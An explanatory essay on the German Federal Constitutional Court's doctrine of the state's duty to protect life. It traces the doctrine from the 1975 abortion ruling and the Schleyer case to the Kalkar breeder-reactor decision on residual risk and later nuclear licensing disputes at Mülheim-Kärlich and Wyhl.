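# The German state's constitutional duty to protect life, from Kalkar to Neubauer, and the residual risk of new technologies

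## How the right to life became a duty of the state to protect

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, opens with a catalogue of fundamental rights, including the right to life, that bind parliament, government and courts. The right to life traditionally limits what the state may do to people. Since 1975 the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe ("the Court") has also read it as requiring the state to protect people from harm that others cause. German lawyers call this obligation the duty to protect (*Schutzpflicht*). Citizens have relied on it in challenging nuclear reactors, chemical weapons depots, mobile phone masts and a climate law they thought too weak.

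The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* gives the first sentence of Article 2(2) as "Every person shall have the right to life and physical integrity." The paragraph allows interference with the right only on the basis of a law, and it does not mention protection against other people.

When the police have a doctor take a blood sample from a driver who smells of alcohol, the state interferes with the driver's physical integrity. Article 2(2) works here as a defensive right, so the state may take the sample only if a statute allows it and the reason is good enough. A drunk driver also threatens the lives of pedestrians, but they cannot invoke Article 2(2) against the driver, because fundamental rights do not in principle protect people directly against private persons, as a text on fundamental rights from the University of Bonn notes. They can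 invoke it against the state, which has a duty to protect them and so must do something about drunk driving.

In this example, the state protects the pedestrians partly by taking blood from drivers, which interferes with the drivers' rights. Christian Calliess, a professor of public law in Berlin, makes the general point that authorities carrying out the duty have to intervene in the fundamental rights of third parties. Every such case therefore has three sides (the state, the person at risk and the person who creates the risk), and a court that orders more protection for one person usually restricts another's freedom.

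### The abortion ruling of 1975

The duty dates from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 25 February 1975*, cited as BVerfGE 39, 1 (volume 39, page 1 of the Court's official reports). In 1974 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, had reformed the criminal law so that abortion went unpunished if a doctor performed it within twelve weeks of conception, with the woman's consent and after counselling. The governments of five Länder (federal states) and 193 members of the Bundestag asked the Court to review the statute.

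On the classic reading of fundamental rights, the Court had little to review, because the state had only stopped threatening to punish private people and was not itself killing anyone. To strike the statute down, the Court had to find in the Basic Law an obligation to keep protecting life, and it did so in several steps.

The Court first interpreted the words "every person" as covering every living human individual, including the unborn from the fourteenth day after conception. It then derived the duty to protect every human life directly from the first sentence of Article 2(2). As a second basis it named Article 1(1), which obliges all state authority to respect and protect human dignity, reasoning that human life has dignity wherever it exists. Scholars disputed whether the unborn child itself holds a fundamental right, and the Court left the question open. It could do so because, under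 a line of its decisions going back to the Lüth judgment of 1958, fundamental rights give individuals claims against the state and also form an objective system of values that guides the whole legal order. An obligation of the state can follow from this system even where nobody has established that a particular person holds the matching claim. The argument depends mostly on this step, which is also the easiest to attack because "values" are much vaguer than rights.

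The justices also drew on history. They read the right to life, like the Basic Law's abolition of the death penalty, as a response to the Nazi regime's mass killing, and concluded that the constitution requires respect for each individual life without exception.

The Court called the duty comprehensive. The state must not itself interfere with life and must also protect it, above all against unlawful interference by others. The higher an interest ranks among the constitution's values, the more seriously the state must take its protection, and human life ranks highest.

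The legislature has the first choice of means. The Court preferred prevention to punishment and called criminal law the last resort, but it held that parliament must use criminal law if it cannot achieve the required protection in any other way. The Court thought this was the case here. It considered the counselling in the 1974 statute too weak to replace the threat of punishment, partly because the doctor who counselled the woman could also perform the abortion. It declared the twelve-week rule void insofar as the rule lifted punishment without a reason that the constitution recognises, and it put temporary rules in its place.

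### Why a duty to protect is harder to enforce

Two of the eight justices, Wiltraut Rupp-von Brünneck and Helmut Simon, dissented. They accepted that the state must protect life, including life before birth, but objected to the majority's readiness to tell parliament how to do so. Their opinion is still one of the clearest accounts of why courts find this duty so difficult.

A defensive right, they argued, has relatively clear content. Somebody challenges an act of the state, and the Court decides whether the act goes too far, using established criteria such as proportionality (whether a measure suits its purpose, is necessary and is not excessive). If it does, the state must stop. A duty to protect sets only an aim, which many different laws might serve, depending on the facts, the priorities and the likely effect of each measure. In the drunk driver example, a court can forbid the blood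 sample if it was unlawful. But if protection against drunk driving is too weak, parliament could lower the alcohol limit, pay for more roadside checks, lengthen driving bans or require devices that keep a car from starting, and a court that chose one of these would be making traffic policy.

The dissenters concluded that the Court should overrule parliament only when parliament has completely disregarded a constitutional value or given effect to it in a manifestly defective way. They also described the search for suitable instruments of review as perhaps one of the main tasks for constitutional courts in the coming decades.

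Their deeper worry was that the majority had turned fundamental rights, which exist to keep the state out, into grounds for new prohibitions, first to protect life and later perhaps to protect health, freedom or the family. The majority answered that a state can often protect one person from another only by limiting the other's freedom, and that a constitution that ruled out criminal law from the start would leave life with much less protection. That seems right, but it shows only that a duty to protect may justify restrictions, which hardly anyone disputed. It does not show that judges are better placed than parliament to say which restrictions work. *Verfassungswidrige Verfassungsrechtsprechung*, an article from the Humanistische Union, a German civil-liberties association, likewise accepts that the Court had jurisdiction over the statute but argues that the majority intruded heavily on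 parliament's power to make law.

### The Schleyer kidnapping

The next test of this duty came in 1977. On 5 September, the Red Army Faction, a far-left terrorist group, kidnapped Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the German employers' association, and murdered his escorts. The kidnappers threatened to kill him too unless the state released eleven named prisoners and let them leave the country. Schleyer's son applied for an injunction to force the federal government and the four Länder responsible for the prisoners to comply. With only a few hours to decide, the Court heard the case behind closed doors on 15 October and ruled the next day.

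The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* (BVerfGE 46, 160) reaffirmed that the state's duty to protect life extends to every human life, binds all state organs and must be taken especially seriously because of life's paramount value. The Court still rejected the application because the responsible organs decide for themselves which measures will protect life effectively. That choice can narrow to a single measure if no other would work. Schleyer's lawyers argued that this was such a case, since only releasing the prisoners could save him, but the Court disagreed.

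The Court reasoned that the state owes protection both to the individual and to all citizens as a group, so it must be free to respond to each kidnapping as the circumstances demand. It also reasoned that if constitutional law fixed the response in advance, terrorists could predict it, and the state would be unable to protect anyone. In 1975 the government had released prisoners to save another hostage, the Berlin politician Peter Lorenz, but the Court held that the guarantee of equal treatment does not require the same decision in every abduction. The kidnappers killed Schleyer within days of the ruling.

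The facts could hardly have made a stronger case. The Court knew who was in danger, who threatened him and what the kidnappers wanted, and it still prescribed no measures. A claim based on the duty is weaker when the harm is more distant and less certain.

Only part of this reasoning carries over to safety law, though. The argument from predictability is specific to blackmail. The operator of a chemical plant gains no hold over the state by knowing the safety rules in advance, and safety law could not function if the operator did not know them. The starting point, that the political organs choose the means, does carry over, as does the exception for cases where only one effective means remains. The 1975 majority had in substance applied that exception when it required parliament to return to the criminal law. In 1977 the Court stated the exception and found that it did not apply.

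### Danger, risk precaution and residual risk

Neither case involved doubt about whether harm would occur. That question is usually the main dispute with new technologies, and German safety law has its own three-level vocabulary for it.

A *danger* (*Gefahr*) is a situation likely enough to cause harm that the state must avert it, such as a leaking gas tank next to a row of houses. *Risk precaution* (*Risikovorsorge*) means measures against possible harm below that threshold. For example, if engineers suspect but cannot show that a new alloy turns brittle after decades, a rule may require thicker tank walls. *Residual risk* (*Restrisiko*) is what remains once the best available knowledge practically excludes harm. The tank might still fail in a way nobody has thought of. Everyone has to accept that possibility and cannot demand that the state remove it.

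Whether the state must act at all depends on these labels, but the border between them moves. In *Die Grundrechte zwischen Eingriffsabwehrrecht und Schutzpflicht*, a seminar paper published by the Freie Universität Berlin, the law student Mario Mosbacher (2023) sets out the usual account. The duty to protect applies only where a danger in the sense of police law exists, but the more valuable the threatened interest, the less likely the harm has to be. For human life, a fairly low probability can be enough. Mosbacher adds that even processes whose harmful effects are far in the future, and therefore rather indefinite, can trigger the duty today. Such cases make it harder to separate danger from precaution.

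There was disagreement from early on about how far the constitution itself, rather than an ordinary statute, requires precaution. Murswiek's long study of the state's responsibility for technical risks, *Die staatliche Verantwortung für die Risiken der Technik* (1985), gives the issue a chapter whose heading ends in a question mark. The lower boundary, between precaution and residual risk, entered constitutional law with the Court's 1978 decision on the fast breeder reactor at Kalkar.

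### Article 20a

In 1994, parliament added Article 20a to the constitution, which extended the state's duty to protect beyond the people covered by Article 2(2) to nature. Environmental awareness had grown, and reunification had made larger changes to the constitution necessary anyway. Under Article 20a, in the translation published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, the state "shall protect the natural foundations of life and animals", mindful also of its "responsibility toward future generations". Parliament carries out this duty by making the necessary laws, and the authorities and courts do so by acting within the law. The article does not give this duty priority over the rest of the constitution.

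Article 20a sets an aim for the state but gives individuals no right to sue on. It still matters to the duty to protect because the Federal Constitutional Court derived a special duty of care from it in the *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), the climate ruling known as Neubauer after one of the complainants. When the science on environmental causes and effects is uncertain, the legislature must still take account of sufficiently reliable indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible. But the article's wording ties it to animals and the natural foundations of life, so it does not obviously cover a technology that threatens people in some other way.

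### How a case reaches the Court

The Court has two Senates of eight justices each, which decide cases separately. A case's file number shows which Senate handled it and what type of proceeding brought it to the Court.

Most cases reach the Federal Constitutional Court as constitutional complaints, which have the letters BvR in their file numbers. Anyone who claims that public authority has violated their fundamental rights may bring one. The alleged violation can be a failure to act. In Neubauer (1 BvR 2656/18 and three further files), some of the complainants challenged Germany's failure to adopt suitable climate measures. Complainants must show that the act or omission affects them presently, individually and directly, and they must normally go through the other courts first. In Neubauer, the Court dismissed the complaints of two associations as inadmissible but examined those of private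 individuals, including some living in Bangladesh and Nepal.

Another court can also refer a question to the Federal Constitutional Court (BvL). A German judge who is convinced that a statute relevant to a case violates the Basic Law may not ignore the statute, but must suspend the case and ask the Court. Kalkar came to the Court this way. *Volume 49* of the Court's published decisions lists it as an order of 8 August 1978, numbered 2 BvL 8/77, where the first 2 stands for the Second Senate.

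The two founding cases reached the Court by rarer routes. The abortion case (1 BvF 1/74 and five others) was an abstract review, in which the Court examines a statute without a concrete dispute. According to the Humanistische Union article, the federal government, a Land government or, at that time, a third of Bundestag members could request this review. Schleyer (1 BvQ 5/77) was an application for an urgent injunction.

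Few constitutional complaints come before a full Senate. Chambers of three justices screen them and can unanimously refuse to accept a complaint for decision. A chamber can also grant a complaint, but only if a Senate has already settled the constitutional question. Chamber decisions therefore apply existing doctrine rather than change it, which limits how far later arguments can rely on them. Chambers issued the decisions on mobile phone masts and on the particle collider at CERN.

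## A fast breeder reactor at Kalkar: the 1978 decision that accepted residual risk

A farmer's objection to a nuclear power station on the lower Rhine first required the German Federal Constitutional Court to decide how much doubt about a dangerous technology the state may leave unresolved. The Court's 1978 ruling, which Taiwan's Judicial Yuan publishes in full in Chinese translation as *快滋生反應器核電廠案*, sets out the facts. On 18 December 1972, two ministers of the Land of North Rhine-Westphalia granted the first partial licence for a reactor at Kalkar, approving the site and the basic design subject to conditions. In February 1973 the farmer, who lived one kilometre away, asked the administrative court in Düsseldorf to annul the licence. The court ruled against him that October.

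The SNR-300 was designed as a fast breeder, a reactor that makes new fuel while it runs. In the inner zone of its core, a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides would split and give off heat. The outer zone would hold uranium-238, which turns into plutonium inside the reactor. Liquid sodium would carry the heat to a second sodium circuit, which would boil water for a 300-megawatt turbine. The light-water reactors that Germany already ran also produce plutonium, but only as a by-product. Supporters of the breeder hoped it would free the country from dependence on scarce natural uranium.

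The farmer claimed that a single accident could cause more than 40,000 cases of lung cancer and more than 10,000 of bone cancer from inhaled plutonium alone. He also warned of a "plutonium economy" beyond the SNR-300, with 120 breeders by 2025, constant transports, large reprocessing plants and police surveillance of everyone who worked near the material. The federal government replied that the SNR-300 was a prototype and did not commit anyone to building more.

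His appeal went to the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia in Münster. On 18 August 1977 its judges suspended the case and asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act was compatible with the Basic Law insofar as it allowed breeders. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), an abstract of the referral, lists the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law, but not the right to life, as the principles the Münster judges thought the section violated. Their main complaint was that parliament had not expressly taken responsibility for the breeder, which they thought it had to do because the consequences were so grave and so hard to reverse (they put the half-life of plutonium-239 at 24,390 years). They feared that under the existing Act the authorities could only react to a development that parliament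 no longer controlled.

Under Section 7, anyone who builds or runs a plant for producing or splitting nuclear fuel needs a licence. The applicant must have reliable and expert managers, trained staff, cover for damages, protection against outside interference and a site that does not conflict with an overriding public interest. The most important condition here, number 3 of the second paragraph, requires the precautions against damage that are necessary according to the state of science and technology. The section contains no figures and no list of reactor types.

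On 8 August 1978 the Court's Second Senate unanimously upheld it.

### What parliament had to decide itself

In German constitutional law, the executive needs a statute before it can substantially affect people's freedom and equality. By the 1970s the Court had developed this rule into the essential-matters doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*). Under this doctrine, Parliament must make the essential decisions itself, especially where they affect fundamental rights, and may not delegate them to the administration.

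The Federal Constitutional Court held that only parliament could decide for or against nuclear power, because the decision affects citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions so deeply and requires such intensive regulation. But it found that parliament had already decided in 1959, when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, and that this decision covered breeder reactors. The Act classes plutonium-239 as a nuclear fuel, and the official reasons for section 7 mention reactors that produce it.

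The Münster judges had wanted a provision in which parliament openly accepted the breeder's possible consequences, but the Court saw no need for one. Parliament is politically responsible for the consequences of its laws whether or not it writes them down, and nobody considers road traffic law unconstitutional just because parliament never declared that it accepts road accidents.

The Court also refused to infer from the principle of democracy that parliament generally ranks above the other branches. The Basic Law gives some far-reaching decisions to other organs, such as the decision to break off diplomatic relations. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a set of English extracts from the American scholar Donald Kommers's casebook, presents the Court as deducing that parliament does have priority, which contradicts the first headnote in the full text.

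Parliament had to decide whether Germany would use nuclear power, but the Court held that it could leave open how safe the plants must be. The Court reasoned that the precision required of a statute depends on its subject, and that reactor safety is poorly suited to precise rules in a statute. The risk of a plant depends on its location, its materials, the reliability of its equipment, the methods of calculation and the behaviour of its staff. These factors change as research advances, and a change in one alters the weight of the others. If engineers add a second, independent cooling system, for instance, the strength of a particular pipe matters less. Parliament could have fixed some stable values, such as radiation limits, but the constitution did not oblige it to fix them all.

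The farmer still had a fair complaint that section 7 was vague. He had argued that it did not even settle whether the necessary precautions depend on how likely an accident is or on how bad it would be, and that administrative courts had read it in contradictory ways. The Court accepted some vagueness as necessary for a workable law and expected regulations, administrative practice and court rulings to reduce it over time. Much of the later nuclear litigation was about who had the authority to settle what the law left vague.

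### Three technical standards

German statutes use three formulas to tie legal duties to technical progress. The Court compared them to show what parliament had gained by choosing the strictest for nuclear plants.

| Standard | Statute the Court cited | What the authority must find out | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | Machine protection act of 1968 | What most practitioners accept | The law trails behind new developments |
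| State of technology | Federal act on air pollution and other emissions | What is technically necessary, suitable and avoidable at the front of development, even without general acceptance | The authority has to enter disputes among engineers |
| State of science and technology | Atomic Energy Act, section 7 | Which precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | The authority also has to take positions in scientific disputes |

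Suppose a laboratory discovers that the steel of a pressure vessel can crack from the inside, and one firm has built a scanner that finds such cracks, but hardly anyone uses it yet. An operator held to the generally recognised rules of technology can wait until most of the trade has adopted the scanner, while one held to the state of technology has to use it now because it works.

Suppose instead that nobody has managed to build a scanner, but research shows that a plant without one is unsafe. An operator bound only to the state of technology would still meet that standard, but one bound to the state of science and technology could not get a licence. The Court said explicitly that section 7 can require precautions beyond what engineers can currently build.

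The Court called this open wording a "dynamic" protection of fundamental rights, because the required level of safety rises with knowledge without parliament having to amend the Act each time. In Kommers's extracts, the Court says that rigid rules would be "regression at the expense of safety". It also thought the executive better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting the requirements, as long as the executive considers all scientifically defensible knowledge and does not decide arbitrarily. The Act lets the authority attach conditions to an existing plant's licence or revoke it.

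The argument is good, and unusual because courts normally treat vagueness in a statute as a threat to rights. But it depends on the authority following the science. The wording can also loosen safety requirements, since new research may show that an expensive precaution was never necessary. A fixed limit would at least have given the farmer a definite standard to hold the authority to.

### The passage on residual risk

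The Court addressed the right to life towards the end of its reasons. Lawyers cite Kalkar for the passage on pages 137 and 140 to 143 of volume 49 of the official reports. Kommers's English extracts include the remarks on residual risk from page 137 but omit the sentences on "practical reason", which are the core of the decision.

The Federal Constitutional Court first distinguished residual damage from residual risk. Section 7 does not permit residual damage. If building and running a plant will injure people in a way that violates their rights, the authority may not license it, however small the injury. Had parliament wanted to permit such injuries, Article 19(1) of the Basic Law would have required it to name the restricted right in the Act, which it did not do here. Section 7 does permit residual risk, a possibility of future damage that nobody can completely rule out.

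The Court held that the law must prevent dangers to fundamental rights from arising, as well as violations of those rights. It based this on the reading of fundamental rights as objective values that it had used in the abortion ruling, and rejected the argument that a mere possibility of harm raises no constitutional objection because it violates nobody's rights. Whether parliament must act, when, and with what rules depends on how serious, close and extensive the possible danger is, on the rank of the threatened interest, and on the existing rules. Because a nuclear accident could be so severe, even a small probability is enough to trigger the duty to protect. The Court had applied this duty in the Schleyer case to a known victim and a known threat, and in Kalkar it extended the duty to an accident that might never happen. It later relied on this step in Neubauer.

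Even a small probability of harm can trigger the duty, but the Court did not require parliament to reduce that probability to zero. It reasoned that engineers infer the risk of future accidents from how often similar things have failed in the past, and use simulations where they lack experience. Such knowledge only approximates the truth, and new experience can correct it. In his lecture *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem* (Technical Risk as a Legal Problem), Marburger (1981) quotes with approval the Court's description of this knowledge as the latest state of possible error that nobody has yet refuted.

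Requiring a law to exclude every danger with absolute certainty would therefore misjudge the limits of human knowledge. It would also rule out nearly every state approval of technology, because no boiler, bridge or railway could meet that standard. Marburger adds that the Basic Law gives the federation powers to legislate on industry, transport and nuclear energy, so it can hardly forbid the risks that come with them. That is right, but a power to legislate on nuclear energy does not imply any particular standard of reactor safety.

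The Court required an estimate guided by *practical reason* (*praktische Vernunft*) rather than certainty. It took the standard for this estimate from the Atomic Energy Act. Parliament had committed the authorities to the best possible defence against dangers and precaution against risks, so they may grant a licence only if damage to life, health and property appears practically excluded, judged by the state of science and technology. Here the Court cited an article from the same year by the lawyer Rüdiger Breuer.

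Some uncertainty remains beyond this threshold. The Court traced it to the limits of human knowledge and called it inescapable. All citizens must therefore bear it as a "socially adequate" burden (*sozialadäquate Last*), one that people can fairly be expected to carry as members of society.

The Court decided less in Kalkar than people who cite the case often assume. The standard of practical exclusion came from a statute, and the Court held that a statute with this standard satisfies the duty to protect. It did not hold that the Basic Law imposes the same standard on every technology, and it left open how much less parliament could have required. It also did not find that the SNR-300 was safe, because it reviewed section 7 only in the abstract. Only the licensing authority's decision on a particular plant could violate the farmer's rights. The Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest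 court for administrative cases, had made a similar point when asked for its opinion. It suggested that if the breeder's dangers proved real and unavoidable, the necessary precautions would be missing and the authority would have to refuse the licence under section 7 as it stood.

### Probability, harm and the missing number

Marburger explains that engineers usually define the risk of a technical system as the probability of damage multiplied by its extent. The Court used the same two quantities. The probability of damage that an authority may tolerate must be as low as possible, and lower the graver the possible damage is.

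The table shows the simplest version of this inverse relation for three imaginary nuclear plants. All the figures are invented.

| Plant | Deaths in the worst accident | Expected frequency | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Once in 100 years | 0.1 |
| B | 1,000 | Once in 10,000 years | 0.1 |
| C | 100,000 | Once in 1,000,000 years | 0.1 |

From A to B, the harm grows a hundredfold and the probability falls to a hundredth, and the same happens from B to C. The average number of deaths per year (the expected value) is therefore the same for all three plants. An authority that looked only at this average would have to license all of them or none.

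Plant A fails the Kalkar test because a fatal accident expected once a century is not practically excluded, even though the average is low. Whether plant C passes depends on where the figure of one in a million comes from. If it rests on long experience with similar plants, the authority may be able to treat the accident as excluded. If it comes from a simulation with untested assumptions, the authority has much less reason to rely on the figure, because the true one could be a thousand times higher. The authority may also decide that even one in a million is too often for an accident that kills 100,000 people, since the Court required the tolerated probability to fall as the harm grows, but not in exact proportion.

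So "practically excluded" is a threshold that a plant has to get below, and an operator cannot make up for a likely small accident by pointing to an unlikely large one elsewhere. The threshold also covers reactor failures that no one has thought of. The multiplication cannot handle these because there is no probability to put into the table, yet somebody has to decide whether the plant may run.

The Court gave no figure for the threshold, such as an annual probability at which an accident counts as excluded. It neither adopted the farmer's cancer estimates nor offered its own. This fits its preference for open wording, since a number fixed in 1978 would have been the kind of rigid rule it had warned against. It also means that people can cite Kalkar in support of many different levels of safety.

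### Does "practical reason" hide a value judgement?

Critics can object that the Court presented a choice as a fact when it attributed the remaining uncertainty to the limits of human knowledge. Engineers can often name a further precaution, such as a second concrete shell around the reactor, that would make a known and already unlikely accident even less likely. If the authority does not require the shell, the added risk remains because somebody has decided that the extra safety is not worth the money, not because of a limit on knowledge.

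Marburger, who thought the Kalkar decision correct, concedes most of this. He gives two reasons why technology is never completely safe. The first, on which he follows the Court, is that knowledge is limited. The second is that people stop improving safety when the cost seems unreasonable given the probability and extent of the damage, and he thinks it would be dishonest to keep quiet about this. He writes that setting any safety standard means accepting the statistically certain death of a large number of people in accidents.

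He defended such decisions as unavoidable because industrial society depends on technology and has limited resources. Giving up a technology also carries risks, and safety rules that made an adequate energy supply impossible could endanger the lives they were meant to protect. Parliament must weigh risk, cost and benefit within the framework set by the Basic Law. He expected people to accept risks more readily if officials talked about this openly.

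A defender of the Court could add that section 7 requires an operator to take a necessary precaution even if it is expensive or hard to build. This supports the Court less than it seems to, because people disagree about whether the second shell is necessary. The state of science does not settle that disagreement, since physicists can only calculate how much the shell would reduce the probability of a release.

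The objection therefore defeats the Court's explanation but weakens its result much less. A court that insisted on absolute safety would also be making a value judgement, and a more drastic one. Still, the explanation matters to the people who carry the risk. Citizens have good reason to bear a burden that is inescapable, but that reason covers only the uncertainty that nobody could reduce. Where more money would reduce the risk, they need a different reason, such as the benefit they get from the electricity. The burden is also less equal than the phrase "all citizens" suggests, since a farmer one kilometre from the reactor bears more of it than a household in Hamburg that uses the same power.

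The farmer had proposed a different test, under which parliament could allow a more dangerous method of producing a good only if safer methods were unavailable. He argued that Germany could do without breeders because forecasts of electricity demand were falling. The Court did not compare alternatives in its reasons. Under its test, an authority must ask whether harm from the plant is practically excluded, but need not consider whether a safer kind of power station would do.

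### The duty to revise

Accepting a residual risk on the best available knowledge makes sense only if someone keeps checking that knowledge. The Federal Constitutional Court drew this conclusion in one of the decision's headnotes, from which German lawyers later developed the duty to revise (*Nachbesserungspflicht*). Under the headnote, the constitution may require parliament to re-examine whether it can keep its original decision if new developments, which it could not foresee when it passed the law, cast decisive doubt on the law's basis.

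This was the Court's answer at Kalkar to the fear of a plutonium economy, and it found that revision was not yet due. The SNR-300 was a prototype, and the government did not expect a decision on the large-scale use of breeders before the 1990s. The reactor's core would hold about 900 kilograms of plutonium, and operators would remove roughly a third of it each year. Two large light-water reactors like those at Biblis, a nuclear power station in Hesse, together discharged about as much plutonium per year as operators would remove from the SNR-300.

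The Court thought nobody could yet know whether a plutonium economy would one day lead to a surveillance state. Hearing evidence would not have helped much, because the answer depended on all kinds of political developments. It would become clear only later whether the decision in favor of the breeder had been useful or harmful. Until then, parliament and government were responsible for the political assessment, and judges had no legal standard for replacing it with their own.

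The Court did attach an obligation to this freedom. All state organs must make every effort to recognise possible dangers early and counter them by constitutional means. If signs appear that these dangers are becoming at all probable, parliament may have to legislate again.

The weakness is that the Court left it mainly to the political organs to judge whether such signs exist. Parliament, which must revise the law, is therefore also the first to decide whether it needs revising. The Bundestag had already spent about three billion marks on breeder development, so it was not a neutral judge of bad news about the technology. The Court cited the government's regular reports and parliament's debates on reactor safety and nuclear waste as proof that parliament was paying attention, but it did not explain what would follow if parliament stopped doing so.

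Parliament did continue to examine the Kalkar reactor. In December 1978, four months after the ruling, the federal research minister answered questions from the opposition, which the Bundesregierung's *Schnell-Brüter-Kraftwerk SNR-300 bei Kalkar* (1978) reproduces. A few days later the Bundestag considered the prototype in plenary session. The agenda of the Deutscher Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) also lists a motion by the governing Social Democrats and Free Democrats for a commission of inquiry.

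### What became of the reactor

The ruling removed the constitutional obstacle, and building went on. Politicians repeatedly disrupted construction, but the plant was complete in 1985, according to Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, where the breeder project began in 1960. By then the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the Land, whose ministers had signed the first licence in 1972, would not let the reactor start. Its backers abandoned the project in 1991, before the reactor had produced any electricity.

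## Nuclear licences after Kalkar: who decides which risks are residual

Kalkar established that citizens must bear a residual risk but did not settle where that risk begins, and every later licence raised the question again. Someone had to decide whether the operator must guard against a bursting pressure vessel, an earthquake or a hijacked airliner, or whether the neighbours must accept the risk. Residents took these disputes to court. In *Aufstieg und Fall der Kernenergie in Deutschland* (2012), a history of German nuclear power and its law, the Bremen legal scholar Gerd Winter reports that they lost most of their cases and that higher courts usually reversed the few they won. The exceptions are nevertheless important to the doctrine.

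### Mülheim-Kärlich: protection through procedure

In January 1975 Rhineland-Palatinate granted a first partial licence for a reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, on the Rhine near Koblenz. The operator then built something different from what the licence described. The First Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a resident's constitutional complaint on 20 December 1979 (BVerfGE 53, 30), but its reasons helped others who sued later.

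Individuals can sue in German administrative courts only over breaches of rules that protect individuals. The courts had traditionally treated public participation as a way to improve official decisions in general, so a neighbour could not sue if an authority failed to put the plans for a reactor on public display as the law required. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this view. As Winter explains, it held that the right to life has a procedural side. If a plant could harm people, the rules that let them take part in the licensing protect their lives in advance, and they can sue over a breach.

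Authorities license reactors in stages, and each partial licence has to include a provisional judgement that the whole plant will be safe. Once a partial licence is final, neighbours cannot use its defects to attack a later one. A resident who waits until the reactor is nearly finished can therefore no longer raise most of the safety questions.

Judges Helmut Simon and Hermann Heußner dissented and put more weight on procedure than the majority did. They argued that where the constitution and the statute leave the required level of safety open, the procedure must be fit to produce the right safety decisions. Otherwise the area between law and technology would become "a legal no man's land". Procedure may be the instrument of review that Simon had looked for in his 1975 abortion dissent. Judges can check whether the authority showed people the plans, heard their objections and looked into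 them, even if they cannot say how thick a containment wall should be.

In practice the instrument proved weak. Winter describes a further test under which a procedural error counts only if there was a concrete possibility that the authority would have decided differently without it. German courts tend to investigate the facts themselves. If they find the licence lawful in substance, they conclude that the error made no difference, and if they find it unlawful, they can rule against it without relying on the error. As a result, Winter finds, hardly any procedural error has ever mattered. The courts also refused to consider objections that residents had not raised by the deadline in the licensing procedure.

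Mülheim-Kärlich became an exception. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016* (2016), its later judgment on the nuclear phase-out, records how the case ended. On 9 September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the first partial licence, and the plant shut down after only 13 months of producing power. The Land issued a new licence, but the administrative courts annulled that one too, with the final ruling in January 1998. This time, according to Winter, the authority had not properly investigated the danger of earthquakes. A court can find that an investigation was inadequate without having the seismological expertise to judge whether the reactor would fail in an earthquake.

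The operator, RWE, sued the Land for damages but dropped the claim in a settlement that gave it the right to produce 107.25 terawatt-hours of electricity in other nuclear plants. Those plants could run longer to produce it, so people near them had to live with a reactor for longer after residents near Koblenz were rid of theirs.

### Wyhl: more precaution, less judicial review

At Wyhl, a village on the upper Rhine, winegrowers first objected to a planned reactor because its cooling towers might change the local climate. In 1975 opponents occupied the building site for nine months. In 1977, a year before Kalkar, the administrative court in Freiburg ruled that the reactor needed burst protection, an extra structure to contain the consequences if the steel pressure vessel around the core broke apart.

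The other safety systems could do little in such an accident, because emergency cooling is useless if the vessel can no longer hold water. Lawrence's dissertation on the constitutional limits of residual nuclear risk, *Grundrechtsschutz, technischer Wandel und Generationenverantwortung* (1989), classes the Freiburg position as a demand for "absolute safety". The label is a little unfair, since the court asked for one more barrier against one kind of failure. But a court that requires a barrier because the harm would be enormous, however unlikely the failure, has no obvious point at which to stop, since the next plaintiff could argue that the burst protection might fail too.

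The appeal court reversed the ruling, and on 19 December 1985 the Federal Administrative Court confirmed the reversal (BVerwGE 72, 300). The operator's side won, but the judgment described the duty of precaution broadly. An authority may not wait until science has established that something causes harm. It must take precautions on suspicion alone if current knowledge does not allow experts to affirm or deny a causal link. It must also consider both mainstream and dissenting scientific opinion.

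The court went further for reactors than German law does for ordinary factories, as a comparison based on Winter shows.

| Question | Ordinary industrial plants | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|
| May the authority weigh precaution against economic interests? | Yes | No |
| Can neighbours sue if precaution is lacking? | No, on the prevailing view | Yes |
| Must the state pay compensation if it orders safety improvements later? | No | Usually |

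Neighbours of a chemical works have to show a danger before they can demand anything. Neighbours of a reactor could demand precaution as well as protection from danger, so the border between the two lost its practical importance. Their claims now depended on where precaution ends and residual risk begins.

The Federal Administrative Court left the executive to draw that border. In the early nuclear cases, judges had checked the technology in every detail, so hearings resembled engineering seminars and judgments sometimes ran to hundreds of pages. From the early 1980s, Winter writes, the courts granted the authorities a margin for assessing scientific and technical disputes, which the authorities could also exercise through general technical rules. Judges reviewed these assessments only for clear errors of fact or evaluation.

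Suppose two groups of metallurgists disagree about whether tiny cracks in a pressure vessel will grow. The licensing authority has to take both views seriously and cannot dismiss one merely because fewer experts hold it. If the authority has considered both and still concludes that a burst is practically excluded, a court will not decide the scientific dispute for itself. But the court can annul the licence if the authority ignored the smaller group or used outdated measurements. The applicant carries the burden of proof, so a fact that nobody can establish counts against the applicant.

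The courts let people sue from anywhere in the area that the worst accident might affect. This allowed more people to go to court, but the courts would examine less in their cases. A resident exposed to less radiation than the legal limit (one millisievert a year in normal operation when Winter wrote) could not sue without substantial arguments that the limit rested on mistaken science.

### How neutral was the executive?

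In Kalkar, the Constitutional Court preferred the executive to parliament for deciding which risks are residual. The case against judges is similar, since a judge considers only one reactor, and only once. But the German licensing authorities were ministries headed by elected politicians.

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, the Social Democrats turned against nuclear power. Winter describes how Länder they governed, sometimes with the Greens, then practised "exit-oriented" enforcement, delaying licences by asking operators for unusually extensive documents. The federal environment ministry was applying the same section of the same Act and had access to the same physics, but the federal coalition still favoured nuclear power, and the minister ordered these Länder to speed up. The Federal Constitutional Court held such orders lawful.

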